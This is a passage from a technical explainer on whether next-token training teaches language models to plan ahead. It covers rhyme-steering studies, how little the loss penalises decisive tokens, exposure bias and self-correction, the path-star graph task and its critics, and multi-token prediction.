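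Size alone doesn't explain these differences. Gemma 2 9B uses the newline, but Llama-3 70B, with almost eight times as many parameters, does not. Within a family, larger models generally rhyme and prepare better, but how far ahead they prepare still depends on the task. Ma and Rui found that on ordinary text, probes predicting eight tokens ahead did no better than guessing from word frequencies. In couplets, where the rhyme came eight tokens after the newline on average, probes at the newline did far better. Hanna and Ameisen tried to produce planning in plain stories by strengthening features for a chosen word. Even in the 14-billion-parameter model, only about 10 per cent of the results included the word, stayed coherent and adapted the preceding phrase to it, as in "had a recurring dream".

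Hanna and Ameisen think that models learn each kind of planning separately because each needs its own mechanism. A model learns one only if it lowers the loss enough, and only after the model has made simpler improvements. Articles such as "a" and "an" are very common in English text, while couplets are rare.

### Models with no further training

Few of these results come from models trained only on next tokens. After pretraining, developers usually fine-tune a model on examples of good answers to instructions, and many then apply reinforcement learning. Claude 3.5 Haiku had received this further training, and the Qwen-3 models in Hanna and Ameisen's main experiments were instruction-tuned. Ma and Rui do not state which versions they used. Planning in these models could therefore have come from the later training. Hanna and Ameisen suggest that reinforcement learning would put more pressure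 on a model to plan, because the model has to continue from text it generated earlier.

Maar and colleagues provide the best check on whether planning arises in pretraining. Eleven of their 23 models were base versions, which had been pretrained but not instruction-tuned. Steering changed the rhyme in these too, and the words leading up to it favoured the intended rhyme more than chance would explain. The base versions of Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 27B also responded to steering at the newline, so the newline's influence on the rhyme appears to arise in pretraining.

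Models also plan ahead when choosing between "a" and "an". Maar and colleagues asked questions whose answers began with either article and steered the models at the question mark from one noun towards another, such as from "elephant" to "whale". All 23 models became more likely to use the article that suited the new noun before they wrote the noun.

Base models showed weaker effects. They rhymed less reliably than their instruction-tuned versions, and the base versions of Gemma 3 1B and Llama 3.2 3B followed the steering much less often than they rhymed without it. Later training could strengthen planning, or it could make a model more likely to treat the words "A rhyming couplet" as a request for one, since the planning measures rise and fall with how often a model rhymes at all. The comparison can't separate the effect of reinforcement learning from that of the rest of the later training.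 Base models may also not fully isolate the effect of next-token training, because their pretraining text may include passages written by models that had further training.

Even so, the base models are evidence that feedback on one token at a time teaches some planning. They choose an article to suit the noun that follows and, at least over the last few words, steer a line towards its rhyme. It is still an open question whether next-token training alone can teach a model to settle on a particular word and build a whole line around it, as Haiku did.

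## Why the loss barely penalises a step into a dead end

Base models can prepare a few words ahead for a noun or a rhyme, but next-token training only weakly pushes them to choose well at the step that decides a proof or a calculation. A bad choice there adds very little to the loss, because the decisive token has the same weight in the average as any other. The training also never shows the model what would have followed from its bad choice.

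### The arithmetic of one fork

Suppose two models train on a worked solution of 1,000 tokens. At one token the solution can take either of two routes, and only the one in the training text leads to the answer. Both models can carry out either route without further mistakes. The first can't distinguish the routes and gives each a probability of 0.5, so its loss at that token is 0.69 nats (the unit when the loss uses natural logarithms). The second gives the right route a probability of 0.99, so its loss there is 0.01 nats. The difference of 0.68 nats is only about 0.0007 nats per token over the whole solution. But when the models write their own solutions, the first succeeds half the time and the second 99 per cent of the time.

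With more forks, small differences in loss go with even larger differences in success:

| Forks in 1,000 tokens | Probability of the right route at each | Loss from the forks, per token | Solutions that succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.0007 | 50% |
| 1 | 0.99 | 0.00001 | 99% |
| 10 | 0.5 | 0.0069 | 0.1% |
| 10 | 0.99 | 0.0001 | 90% |
| 100 | 0.99 | 0.0010 | 37% |
| 100 | 0.999 | 0.0001 | 90% |

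With ten forks, a model that almost never succeeds has a loss only about 0.007 higher than one that succeeds nine times in ten. Myopic training raised GPT-2's loss by 0.12 in Wu and colleagues' experiment, about eighteen times as much. A model could match the gain from mastering a single fork by raising its probability for every other true token by 0.07 per cent, for example from 0.4000 to 0.4003, without solving any more problems.

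The model does learn something at the fork. The slope of the penalty there is −0.5, the same as when the model is equally unsure whether to write "begin" or "start". Large training sets also contain many forks. If one token in 1,000 were a fork, LLaMA-3's 15 trillion tokens would include 15 billion of them. But a model has limited capacity, and training favours whatever lowers the total loss most. A rule that helps the model choose correctly at many forks, such as keeping track of minus signs, may lower the loss enough for the model to learn it. An insight that helps at only one kind of fork in one kind of proof competes for that capacity with thousands of small improvements in predicting names, spellings and turns of phrase.

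Forks in real output can be just as inconspicuous. *Fork-Think with Confidence* (2026) describes a method that branches from chosen tokens in a model's solutions to problems from AIME, an American school mathematics competition. The most common branching tokens were variables, digits, brackets and signs such as "=" and "−". On the 2024 problems, 83 per cent of the branching points came in the middle of a key reasoning step or right after it. The method uses the model's confidence to choose these points, so they may not be typical of all forks. *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation* (2024) looked for tokens at which the likely outcome changed and found almost no correlation between these changes and the token's probability. The model gave many of the clearest forks a high probability, so a low probability or a large penalty is not a reliable sign of a decisive step.

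### When a lower loss doesn't bring more success

Success depends on the product of the probabilities at the forks, so the average loss can be a poor guide to it. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Coverage Principle*, propose the coverage profile as a measure instead. For a chosen number N, this is the fraction of responses in the data whose true probability is at least N times the probability the model gives them. In the example with ten forks and even odds, the right combination of routes has a true probability of 1, and the model gives it 1/1,024. Someone who drew 1,000 solutions from this model and could recognise a correct one would find one about 62 per cent of the time. Chen, Huang and colleagues prove that this kind of search, called Best-of-N sampling, succeeds when few responses are underweighted by a factor of N or more.

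When models were trained on a graph-reasoning task, their divergence from the data fell steadily, but coverage sometimes got worse. A model with a lower loss could therefore be less likely to produce a correct answer within N attempts.

Their main theorem is more favourable to next-token training, because it shows that minimising the next-token loss also tends to improve coverage, which can improve faster than the loss. In their experiment, lengthening the problems increased the final divergence in proportion to the length but left the final coverage unchanged. The theorem assumes that the model can represent the data's distribution exactly, and good coverage of the data is useful only if the data contains enough correct answers. Under these conditions, a model may often take the wrong route at a fork and still find the right one within a reasonable number of attempts.

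### No practice at continuing from a wrong turn

Under teacher forcing, a model that gives the wrong route a probability of 0.5 incurs a penalty of only 0.69 at the fork. The penalty is the same whether the wrong route would have added one extra line or hundreds of tokens of useless working. The model also isn't trained to recover from its own wrong turns, because they never appear in a prefix.

Researchers call this mismatch between training and generation exposure bias. *Why Exposure Bias Matters* (Arora, El Asri and colleagues, 2022) describes how an odd token makes the text so far unfamiliar to the model, which makes another odd token more likely. The paper compares language modelling to imitation learning, in which a program learns to act from recordings of an expert. The prefix corresponds to the situation and the next token to the action. Teacher forcing is then equivalent to behaviour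 cloning, which trains the program to copy the expert's action in each recorded situation. For example, recordings of an expert driver who never leaves the road don't show how to get back onto it.

*Generalization in Generation* (2019) treats exposure bias as a question of how well a model generalises. A model that has learned the subject may continue an unfamiliar prefix well, just as it can answer a new question from a user. Teacher forcing on human text never trains a model to continue its own output, but how much harm this does has to be measured.

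### How errors could accumulate

The formula for accumulating errors, (1 − ε)^L, multiplies the chances of getting each of L tokens right. At a 1 per cent error rate, it gives a 13 per cent chance of matching a 200-token answer exactly. Exposure bias does not affect this probability, because after one error the response has already failed to match.

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, rearrange the formula to calculate how long a task a model can complete. If the model gets each step right with probability p and never corrects itself, it completes a task of ln(s)/ln(p) steps with probability s. For a 50 per cent chance of success, that is 69 steps at 99 per cent accuracy per step and 693 at 99.9 per cent. At high accuracy, dividing the error rate by ten therefore makes the feasible task about ten times as long.

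Exposure bias matters when one counts all the errors in a response. *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2010) showed that an imitator's errors can grow with the square of the task's length, rather than in proportion to it. Suppose the learner errs with probability ε at each step in situations the expert would have reached. In the worst case, its first error leads to an unfamiliar situation and every later action is wrong too. A first error at step t of T then makes T − t + 1 actions wrong. Multiplying each of these counts by ε and adding them up gives about εT²/2 errors. With ε = 0.001 and T = 200, the learner makes about 20 errors on average, compared with 0.2 if errors don't spread.

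Arora and colleagues apply the result to text, where the total error lies between Tε and T²ε. The upper end is the most error that a given error rate permits, and the actual total is usually lower. *Provably Breaking the Quadratic Error Compounding Barrier in Imitation Learning, Optimally* (2021) notes that the quadratic relationship cannot be improved for behaviour cloning, but that in Ross and Bagnell's worst case a single demonstration is enough to learn the task perfectly. Ross and Bagnell's remedy was to let the learner's actions influence the situations it trains on, as training on rollouts does for text.

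To see where real text falls in this range, Arora and colleagues had a 117-million-parameter GPT-2 continue 20,000 passages to a length of up to 512 tokens. The accumulated error grew almost as fast as the square of the length. Sampling produced 39 per cent more error than there would have been without accumulation, and always taking the most probable token produced 61 per cent more. Perplexity, the standard measure of a language model, does not capture this extra error because it is computed from the average loss on human-written prefixes. However, they measured error against another GPT-2, fine-tuned on Wikipedia text, so a departure from that model's predictions counted as an error even if a reader would have found nothing wrong.

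### Unequal and clustered errors

Large models can write many coherent pages, which would be nearly impossible if every token carried an independent 1 per cent risk of ruining the text. Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Exponential Decay*, argue that only a small share of tokens carries most of the risk. They call these key tokens and replace the usual formula with

P(correct) ≈ (1 − e_key)^k × (1 − e_non)^(n − k),

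where n is the number of tokens, k the number of key tokens, and e_key and e_non the error rates on key and other tokens. They cite a measurement by Fang and colleagues in which about 9 per cent of tokens in natural text depended strongly on distant context. If 90 tokens in 1,000 are key tokens with an error rate of 1 per cent, and the rest are safe, the whole text is correct 40 per cent of the time. If all 1,000 tokens had that error rate, the figure would be 0.004 per cent.

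The revised formula makes long correct texts easier to explain, but it does not solve the fork problem. The example with ten forks is a special case of the formula, with k = 10 and no errors elsewhere. The fewer tokens decide the outcome, the smaller their share of the average loss. According to Arbuzov and colleagues, Fang and colleagues found that perplexity on the key tokens alone correlated at about −0.96 with performance on long-context tasks, whereas perplexity on the other tokens had almost no correlation with it. These key tokens depend on distant context and need not be forks, but the result shows how an average over all tokens can hide how well a model predicts the ones that matter.

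Arbuzov and colleagues say their formula combines other people's results, and nobody has measured all its quantities together on one benchmark. They also assume that key tokens become rarer as a text gets longer, so that reliability falls slowly or even levels off. That may be true of an essay on one topic, but it is less likely for a long calculation, where each new step can bring another chance of error.

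Errors also cluster, which can raise the share of fully correct texts without lowering the average error rate. Suppose a model makes no errors on half of its problems and has a 2 per cent error rate per token on the other half. The average is still 1 per cent, but 51 per cent of its 200-token answers are correct, compared with 13 per cent if the errors were spread evenly across problems. Within a single answer, however, clustering can mean that one error leads to more.

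Sinha and colleagues measured this on a task that required no planning. They gave models a dictionary that paired common five-letter words with numbers, then named one word per turn and asked for the running total. All but the two smallest models were almost perfect on the first turn. By turn 15, even the best of them, Qwen3-32B, had made an error in more than half of its runs. At a constant error rate of 1 per cent per turn, that would have taken 69 turns.

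Sinha and colleagues edited the record of the model's earlier answers to find out why accuracy fell. When the record had no errors, models with more than 200 billion parameters were still almost perfect at turn 100. Accuracy fell as the researchers inserted more wrong answers, and making the models larger did not fix this. They suggest that the cause is next-token training itself, which teaches a model to produce the most likely continuation of what it has read. In human writing, a column of wrong sums probably continues with another wrong sum. If they are right, a model that imitates text better may also be more likely to repeat its own mistakes, so the problem is not only a lack of practice.

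### Noticing and repairing mistakes

A model that detects its mistakes can leave a dead end by backtracking. Bachmann and Nagarajan suggested that a program wrapped around the model could do this for it. In the example with ten forks and even odds, a program that detected each wrong turn immediately would need about 20 choices on average to pass all ten. A program that could check only the finished solution would need about 1,024 complete attempts. Backtracking therefore helps more the earlier the program can detect a wrong turn. Early detection is difficult because the text in a dead end still looks acceptable.

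Asking a model to check its own work can make the results worse. *MatSciBench* (2025), a test of reasoning in materials science, had five models without extended reasoning review their answers. They made 342 answers worse and improved 233, and accuracy fell by a net 2.1 per cent. The damage was greatest on easy questions, where more of the original answers were right. Checking a solution in materials science often takes nearly as much knowledge as finding it.

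Models can nonetheless repair many errors as they write. *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning* (2025) describes tests in which researchers inserted errors into models' reasoning. Every model corrected some of the errors, including models not advertised as trained to do so. All of them still lost meaningful accuracy except R1, DeepSeek's reasoning model. Reasoning models write out long working before they answer, and developers usually train them with rewards for correct results.

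Models often recover from an error without correcting it in the text. *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reports tests on school arithmetic problems with an error planted in the working. Versions of R1 reached the right answer while leaving the error in place in 55 to 78 per cent of cases, and openly corrected it in fewer than 6 per cent. Qwen3-4B, by contrast, recovered openly in 43 per cent of these problems and 82 per cent of a harder set. The argument that any error is fatal therefore fails even for problems with only one correct answer.

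A model may catch a planted error more easily than one it makes itself. In *Lost at the Beginning of Reasoning* (2025), reasoning models whose first step was wrong usually gave a wrong final answer, and the paper concludes that people overstate these models' ability to correct themselves. Problem difficulty may explain part of the link, since a hard problem makes both the first step and the final answer more likely to be wrong.

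*Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) places the same mistake either in the user's message or in the model's own unfinished answer and compares how often the model corrects it. A model that corrected 80 per cent of the errors in the user's message and 20 per cent of those in its own answer would have a "blind spot" of 75 per cent. Across 14 open models without extended reasoning, the average was 64.5 per cent. Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89 per cent, so the models had much of the necessary knowledge but did not use it. When Tsui presented errors that models had made themselves as a user's, the models recognised only 4 to 11 per cent of them. They may have lacked the knowledge to recognise the rest, so the blind-spot figure is weak evidence of how often models miss their own mistakes in normal use.

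Reasoning models had almost no blind spot in Tsui's tests. In the running-total task, Qwen3 models with reasoning switched on were no less accurate at turn 100 when every earlier answer in the record was wrong. Sinha and colleagues think reinforcement learning may have shifted these models from continuing the text towards completing the task correctly. However, the models also worked out each turn without referring to their earlier answers, and removing the old answers helped ordinary models too.

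Reasoning also greatly lengthened the tasks that models could finish in one turn. With at least 80 per cent accuracy, GPT-5 could complete up to 2,176 additions, Claude 4 Sonnet 432 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120. If errors were independent and never corrected, GPT-5's result would imply about one error in 10,000 steps. The result shows that accumulating errors do not set a low, fixed limit on the length of a model's output, although all three models date from 2025 and adding numbers is much simpler than finding a proof.

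### What imitation can teach

The remaining objection to the dead-end argument is orthonormal's own caveat that people mostly publish solutions that work, so a model that imitates them well will avoid familiar dead ends. But on a new problem the model has to work out which route will succeed, and a gain of 0.0007 nats per token provides little training signal for developing that ability.

Polished text also leaves out failed attempts, so it doesn't show how to recover from them. Tsui counted words that often introduce a correction, such as "Wait" and "However", in collections of example answers for fine-tuning. In five ordinary collections, at least half of the answers contained none. In two of the collections written by reasoning models, the typical answer contained 30 such words in one and 170 in the other.

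A model trained on text that includes false starts learns both to make them and to recover from them. If one in ten solutions in the training data starts on a wrong route and then corrects it, a model that imitates the data perfectly will start on a wrong route 10 per cent of the time, but it will also have learned how to get back. If only the final answer matters, this model may be better than one that goes wrong 1 per cent of the time and never recovers, provided that it nearly always detects its errors.

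Models can also learn to recover from errors through teacher forcing. Tsui fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on 5,306 examples of reasoning that included corrections, and its blind spot shrank by 76 per cent. The model improved on mathematical problems even though over 98 per cent of the examples were not about mathematics. This training penalised each token separately, so recovery doesn't always require a longer loss horizon. But the examples came from reasoning models, and Tsui credits reinforcement learning based on final results with encouraging such models to make and correct errors.

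## A path-finding task that next-token training fails to learn

A decisive token has little weight in the loss when it is one of a thousand, but models can fail to learn it even when it has more weight and appears often. Bachmann and Nagarajan built a path-finding task in which the decisive token is one of a handful and occurs in every example. Models trained on it by teacher forcing learned the other tokens almost perfectly but guessed the decisive one at random.

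### The path-star task

The task uses a graph, a set of numbered points (nodes) joined by arrows. Several arms of equal length lead away from a start node, and one of them ends at the goal. The model has to write the path from start to goal. Here is a small example with three arms, in which the start is 7 and the goal is 8:

```
    ┌→ 3 → 9 → 4
7 ──┼→ 5 → 1 → 8   (goal)
    └→ 2 → 6 → 0
```

The model receives only a list of the drawing's arrows in random order, for example 2→6, 7→5, 9→4, 1→8, 7→3, 6→0, 5→1, 7→2, 3→9, followed by the start and the goal. The correct answer is 7, 5, 1, 8. The numbers and the order of the arrows change with every example, so the model has to learn a method that works for any numbering.

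Only the step from 7 to 5 is hard. Three arrows leave 7, and nothing about 3, 5 or 2 shows which of them leads to 8. After that, each node has only one outgoing arrow. A model that picks 3 can follow valid arrows to 4 but can never reach 8.

The task is easy if you work backward from the goal. The only arrow into 8 comes from 1, and the only arrow into 1 comes from 5, so the path must start with 7, 5. To work backward, the model must do all the lookups internally before it writes the first node. *Discrete Diffusion Models Exploit Asymmetry to Solve Lookahead Planning Tasks* (2026) points out that a single next-token prediction here requires more lookahead as the arm gets longer.

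### How the answer gives itself away

During teacher forcing, the model reads the correct path up to each node it has to predict:

| Path so far | Next node | Simplest way to find it |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 5 | Trace the arrows back from 8 |
| 7, 5 | 1 | Find the arrow that starts at 5 |
| 7, 5, 1 | 8 | Find the arrow that starts at 1, or copy the goal |

In the second and third rows, the model can ignore the goal and look up a single arrow. Bachmann and Nagarajan call this the Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reacting to its trainer's involuntary cues. The cheat works on every example, so training on more data doesn't discourage it.

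The Clever Hans cheat relies on the correct answer, which the model can read during training but must produce itself afterwards. A model that has learned the cheat can therefore fail even on new examples of the kind it was trained on. Researchers more often worry about shortcuts from the question to the answer, which work on the training data but break down on unfamiliar kinds of question.

In *The Mystery of the Pathological Path-star Task for Language Models* (2024), the model first learned to predict the start node, then the goal, which always comes last in the answer. It then learned the nodes in between by using the cheat. Its accuracy on the first node after the start improved on the training graphs through overfitting, but stayed at chance on new graphs.

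Once the model has learned the cheat, the first node accounts for nearly all the remaining loss. With three arms, a model that guesses evenly has a loss of ln 3, or 1.10, at that token and almost none elsewhere. Unlike a fork in a long solution, this choice doesn't compete with other things the model could learn. However, the loss at the first node doesn't show the model how to choose the right arm.

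The model could have learned to find the first node by learning to predict the later ones. Node 1 is one step back from the goal, node 8, and node 5 is two steps back, so a model that found 1 by stepping back from 8 would need only one more step to find 5. But the cheat already predicts 1 correctly, so training doesn't teach the model the backward step. Bachmann and Nagarajan call the first node an "indecipherable token" because the cheat removes the supervision that would have made it learnable.

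They state the difficulty as a proposition. Suppose the model assembles its method from a set C of candidate subroutines, such as "find this node in the list and return the number two places before it". The correct method chains l of these subroutines, and changing any one of them completely changes the first few tokens of the answer. Learning the method from those tokens alone takes time of order |C|^l or more. With ten candidates and five steps, there are 100,000 possible methods. A method with four correct steps scores no better than one with none, because a single wrong lookup leads to an arbitrary node.

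The proposition has several exceptions, which Bachmann and Nagarajan list:

- The model may already have seen the task with the intermediate steps written out.
- It may be inclined to use the same subroutine at every step. It then has only |C| methods to try, and for path-star graphs one of them is correct.
- The graphs may be so small, relative to the amount of training data, that it can memorise the possible arrangements.
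- The path may be short enough for a search to succeed.

They also acknowledge that a transformer might find a solution that does several steps in parallel, and that they have not formally proved their overall argument. The proposition applies to a learner that gets no credit for a partly correct method. Only experiments can show whether this is true of a real network.

### Guessing among the arms

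For each experiment, Bachmann and Nagarajan generated 200,000 graphs with the same number and length of arms, labelling the nodes with numbers from 0 to 99. The test graphs came from the same distribution. They trained GPT-Mini, a 12-layer transformer, from scratch and fine-tuned GPT-2 Large, a pretrained transformer with 36 layers. They also trained Mamba, a recurrent network that doesn't use attention, to see whether the problem was specific to transformers. Some networks start to generalise long after they have memorised their training data, so the researchers trained the models that needed less compute for up to 500 passes through the data.

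With d arms, every model's accuracy was close to 1/d, the accuracy expected from picking an arm at random and following it. On paths of five nodes, including the start, the three models scored 49 to 50 per cent with two arms, 19 to 20 per cent with five and 8 to 10 per cent with ten. With 20 arms, even the training graphs were hard to fit.

To check for the cheat, the researchers gave the models a random neighbour of the start as the first node. On all graphs with up to ten arms, the models then followed that arm to its end at least 95 per cent of the time, whether or not it led to the goal. GPT-Mini made few mistakes once it had the right first node, even on paths of 40 nodes, so compounding errors did not cause the failure.

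Two changes to the training tested the explanation. In the first, the model wrote the path backwards, as 8, 1, 5, 7, so that it could find each node from the previous one with a single lookup. The second, called teacherless training, kept the original order but replaced the answer in the model's input with identical dummy tokens. In the example, the model would have to predict 5, 1 and 8 from the graph alone, so it couldn't use 5 to find 1. Other researchers had proposed this technique to make generation faster.

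The table gives GPT-2 Large's accuracy in per cent. The "first node only" column is for a version trained to output just that node.

| Arms | Nodes in path | Standard | First node only | Reversed | Teacherless |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 | 48.9 | 50.2 | 99.9 | 99.9 |
| 2 | 20 | 49.2 | 50.4 | 99.9 | 0.0 |
| 5 | 5 | 19.4 | 18.9 | 99.6 | 99.0 |
| 10 | 5 | 10.3 | 10.4 | 99.8 | 97.8 |
| 20 | 5 | 3.5 | 4.5 | 99.9 | 0.0 |

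The model also failed when it had only the first node to learn, so the cheat seems to remove the help that the later nodes could have given, rather than damage the model's ability to learn the first node. Reversal worked for the two smaller models as well, except with 20 arms. Its success shows that the networks can learn each backward lookup when it has its own training target, but not that they can do the whole chain before writing anything, because a reversed answer needs only one lookup per token.

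The teacherless results are better evidence of that ability. To write the first node correctly, GPT-2 Large had to work out the path and hold it in its hidden states. On graphs with five arms, its accuracy rose on the later nodes before the earlier ones. This suggests that it learned to work backwards from the goal, although nobody had trained it to write the path in reverse.

Teacherless training often failed, however. GPT-2 Large solved two-arm graphs with paths of ten nodes but scored zero on paths of 20 nodes. GPT-Mini succeeded only on the smallest graphs, and Mamba on none. In most of these failures, the model could not even fit the training graphs, probably because it no longer had an easy method to start from. Removing the cheat therefore helps only if the model can make some progress without it. Related methods have since solved the task too. *How Transformers Learn to Plan via Multi-Token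 Prediction* (2026) trained models to predict two tokens at once, and *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) trained them to predict their own next hidden state.

### Frydenlund's reply

Bachmann and Nagarajan blame next-token training for the failure. In *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration*, Frydenlund (2025) replies that decoder-only transformers, such as the GPT models, can learn the task by next-token prediction if the training examples are slightly different.

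Frydenlund trained small eight-layer transformers on 100 million freshly generated graphs, usually with five runs for each condition. Without further changes, every run failed, even on graphs with only nine nodes. Given the number of training graphs, a shortage of examples was not the cause. For various changes, the table shows the percentage of runs that exceeded 95 per cent accuracy on graphs with three arms. A dash means Frydenlund did not report that combination.

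| Change to training | 5 nodes in path | 7 nodes | 9 nodes | 12 nodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | – | – |
| List each arm's arrows in order | 100 | 60 | 0 | 0 |
| Hide or replace some answer tokens | 80 | 100 | 80 | 0 |
| Rank all the remaining nodes | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Train mostly on branching arms | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Put the goal anywhere on the arm | 100 | 80 | – | – |
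| Mix shorter paths with full-length ones | 100 | 20 | 20 | – |

The first change leaves the arms interleaved but lists each arm's arrows in order from the start outwards. Because each token can attend only to earlier ones, this fixed order means the model doesn't have to learn a separate method for each possible arrangement of two neighbouring arrows. The ranking method adds a second loss, which trains the model to score all the remaining nodes on the path above other nodes, with the nearest ones highest. It is the only one of these methods that goes beyond next-token prediction.

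Frydenlund argues that these changes, except for the order of the arrows, work because they provide easier versions of the same search. When the goal in the example is 1 instead of 8, the model can find 5 by stepping back once. After it learns that, it needs only one more step when the goal is 8. Hiding the 5 in the path "7, 5" has a similar effect, because the model must then find 1 by stepping back from 8.

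Even when the goal is moved, the model can still cheat by predicting every later node from the one before. Frydenlund concludes that preventing the cheat is unnecessary as long as the model can learn the search in stages. The original task prevents this staged learning by revealing too much of the answer, which Frydenlund calls "supervision adulteration".

This explanation agrees with Bachmann and Nagarajan that models don't learn the backward search from the later nodes, but attributes the failure to the design of the examples. The strongest evidence comes from moving the goal and mixing path lengths, because both leave the loss and teacher forcing unchanged. These results show that models can learn this search through next-token training, but not that they learn it well. Even the ranking method, the most successful of the changes, failed in every run on three-arm graphs with 15 nodes per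 path. Moving the goal worked in 16 of 20 runs in Frydenlund's setting, but in only 3 of 20 in a setting closer to the original, with a fixed training set and 100 possible labels.

Frydenlund also doubts that the task measures planning. In another experiment, the model had to list the first and last node of every arm before it gave its answer. For the example graph, the list sorted by first node would be 2 and 0, 3 and 4, 5 and 8. The models learned to list the first nodes in order but could not match them with the right ends, although each first node leads to only one end, so they had no choice to make. Only 4 of 80 runs with lists of this kind succeeded. The hard part therefore seems to be following a chain of arrows without writing down the nodes in between. This is a narrower failing than an inability to plan, but it still matters because a model often has to follow a chain of consequences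 to recognise and avoid a dead end.

### Larger models and memorised graphs

In *The Depth Ceiling*, Xu, Jettkant and Ruis (2026) tested how long a chain models can learn to follow internally. They trained each model to output only the first node, using graphs of a single depth (the number of nodes on each arm after the start). They used a lenient standard, counting a model as successful at a given depth if it did clearly better than chance for at least one number of arms.

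A transformer with 1.6 million parameters, trained from scratch, succeeded at depth three and failed at four. This seems to agree with the complete failure that Bachmann and Nagarajan reported, because the shortest paths in their results had four nodes after the start. Xu and colleagues, however, present it as a contradiction. The example graph at the beginning of this section has a depth of three, which a small model can often learn.

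Much larger models did only a little better. GPT-4o and Qwen3-32B reached depth five after fine-tuning. Xu and colleagues could not fine-tune GPT-5.4, a model from March 2026, but it reached depth seven with a few solved examples in its prompt and its written reasoning switched off.

Fine-tuned models never beat chance when trained directly on depths of six, seven or eight, yet models trained at depth five solved some graphs of those depths. They could carry out a longer search than they could learn from the final answer alone, as the lost-supervision argument would predict. Xu and colleagues also cite work by Saparov and colleagues, in which small transformers learned to search at least 15 steps ahead almost perfectly when their training mixed shallow and deep problems. This supports Frydenlund's view that the mix of examples matters, though Frydenlund notes that Saparov and colleagues also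 found learning got harder as graphs grew.

Next-token training can succeed at this task when the model has memorised the graph. In *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why*, Noroozizadeh, Nagarajan and colleagues (2025) took all their examples from one very large path-star graph. The model learned each arrow as a separate fact and was trained to write the full path to some of the arm ends. It was then tested on paths to other ends, which it had never seen in full. The model succeeded even on massive graphs, although the large ones required training on each arrow in both directions.

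Noroozizadeh and colleagues attribute this to how the model stores the arrows. Its representations of the nodes came to reflect their distances in the graph, even between nodes that had never appeared together. Finding the right first node then takes something like a single comparison instead of a chain of lookups, so the assumption behind the exponential search no longer holds. A pretrained language model also stores much of its knowledge in its parameters, so failure on a graph in the prompt may not predict how well it can reason from what it has learned. But they caution that the evidence for this kind of reasoning is limited to symbolic tasks, and that results in natural language are mixed.

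### From graphs to ordinary text

Bachmann and Nagarajan conjecture that the same argument applies to plots in novels. In their example, Alex and Bob are friends fighting an evil king until Bob suddenly turns on Alex. As he dies, Bob reveals that he was a double agent and had failed on purpose. Under teacher forcing, the model predicts this explanation after reading about the betrayal and the confession, so it can fit the explanation by simple deduction and learns little from it about how to set up a betrayal.

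Stories differ from path-star graphs in ways that should make the problem less severe. The distance between a set-up and its resolution ranges from two lines in a joke to most of a long novel, so a large collection of text contains easier versions of the same task. Reviews and plot summaries often reveal the resolution before they describe the events that lead to it, which has much the same effect as reversing the path. Bachmann and Nagarajan limit their conjecture to models trained only on raw stories, without annotations. Frydenlund considers the conjecture unfounded or at least extremely limited, but neither paper tests it on stories.

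Rhyme is a closer test in real language. A model in training could predict the last word of a couplet from the earlier rhyme and the words just before it, without preparing for it, which would be a form of the Clever Hans cheat. Yet the base models that Maar and colleagues studied learned to prepare for a rhyme, at least over the last few words. So a model can learn to look ahead even when a cheat is available. Couplets are also more forgiving than path-star graphs, because many different lines can lead to an acceptable rhyme.

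Models given standard next-token training failed outright on the path-star task, but in tests on other artificial tasks they only learned more slowly. Bachmann and Nagarajan trained GPT-Mini to add three-digit numbers. It learned fastest when it wrote the digits of the sum in reverse, more slowly with teacherless training and slowest with standard training. They suspect that standard training led the model to a weaker form of the cheat, in which the first digits of the answer give clues about the later ones.

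*Roll the dice & look before you leap* (2025) extends the argument to open-ended tasks, such as writing two siblings followed by their parent. The natural method is to choose the parent first and then pick two of its children. A model trained on next-token prediction instead learns to predict the second sibling from the first. The paper estimates that this takes n times as much data if each parent has n children, because the model has to learn pair by pair which children go together.

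None of these experiments used ordinary prose, and Bachmann and Nagarajan say it is unclear whether the failure occurs in everyday text generation. The failure is more plausible in mathematics. A proof may begin "let δ = ε/3" because the author first worked out a later inequality and found that it needed a 3. A model trained on the finished proof can check each later line against the choice of δ without learning how to make that choice. Textbooks contain many such proofs of varying difficulty, which should help in the way Frydenlund describes, but an unfamiliar proof may still require a longer chain of steps than the model can follow internally.

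A model can avoid that limit by writing out its working before it chooses the first line. Xu and colleagues trained models to write the path back from the goal before answering, and the models solved graphs of depth 20, the deepest tested, after only 20 training updates. This was still next-token training, but the examples included the search missing from the original answers.

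## Training a model to predict several tokens ahead

Written-out working supplies the steps that a finished answer leaves out, but most text doesn't include it. Multi-token prediction (MTP) uses text as it is and trains the model to predict several tokens ahead from each prefix, rather than only the next one. Several leading developers of open models now use MTP in pretraining. On some small puzzles, models that otherwise fail perform almost perfectly when trained with MTP. The gains are smaller in large models, and developers value the extra predictions at least as much for making generation faster.

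### The loss and the parallel design

For a text x₁, x₂, x₃ and so on, the MTP loss with k future tokens is

L = −Σₜ [log p₁(xₜ₊₁ | x₁…xₜ) + log p₂(xₜ₊₂ | x₁…xₜ) + … + log pₖ(xₜ₊ₖ | x₁…xₜ)],

where pᵢ is the model's distribution for the token i places ahead. With k = 1, this is the ordinary next-token loss.

Suppose k = 2 and the model has read "She ate". It gives "an" a probability of 0.10, as before, for a penalty of 2.30. It also has to predict the token after that without seeing "an". If it gives "apple" a probability of 0.05, that adds a penalty of 3.00. One position later, the model has read "an" and predicts "apple" again, now with a probability of 0.40 and a penalty of 0.92.

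The model can reduce the penalty of 3.00 only if its hidden state at "ate" contains information about the food. MTP rewards this directly at "ate". Ordinary training can also encourage it, but only through attention, and only if the later position can't easily compute the same information.

Gloeckle, Youbi Idrissi and colleagues (2024), in *Better & Faster Large Language Models via Multi-token Prediction*, used a design with parallel heads:

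1. A shared network, the trunk, reads the prefix and produces a hidden state.
2. Each of k output heads, which are transformer layers with their own parameters, processes that state separately.
3. A final matrix, which all the heads share, turns each result into probabilities for one future token.
4. Training sends the gradients of all k penalties back into the trunk.

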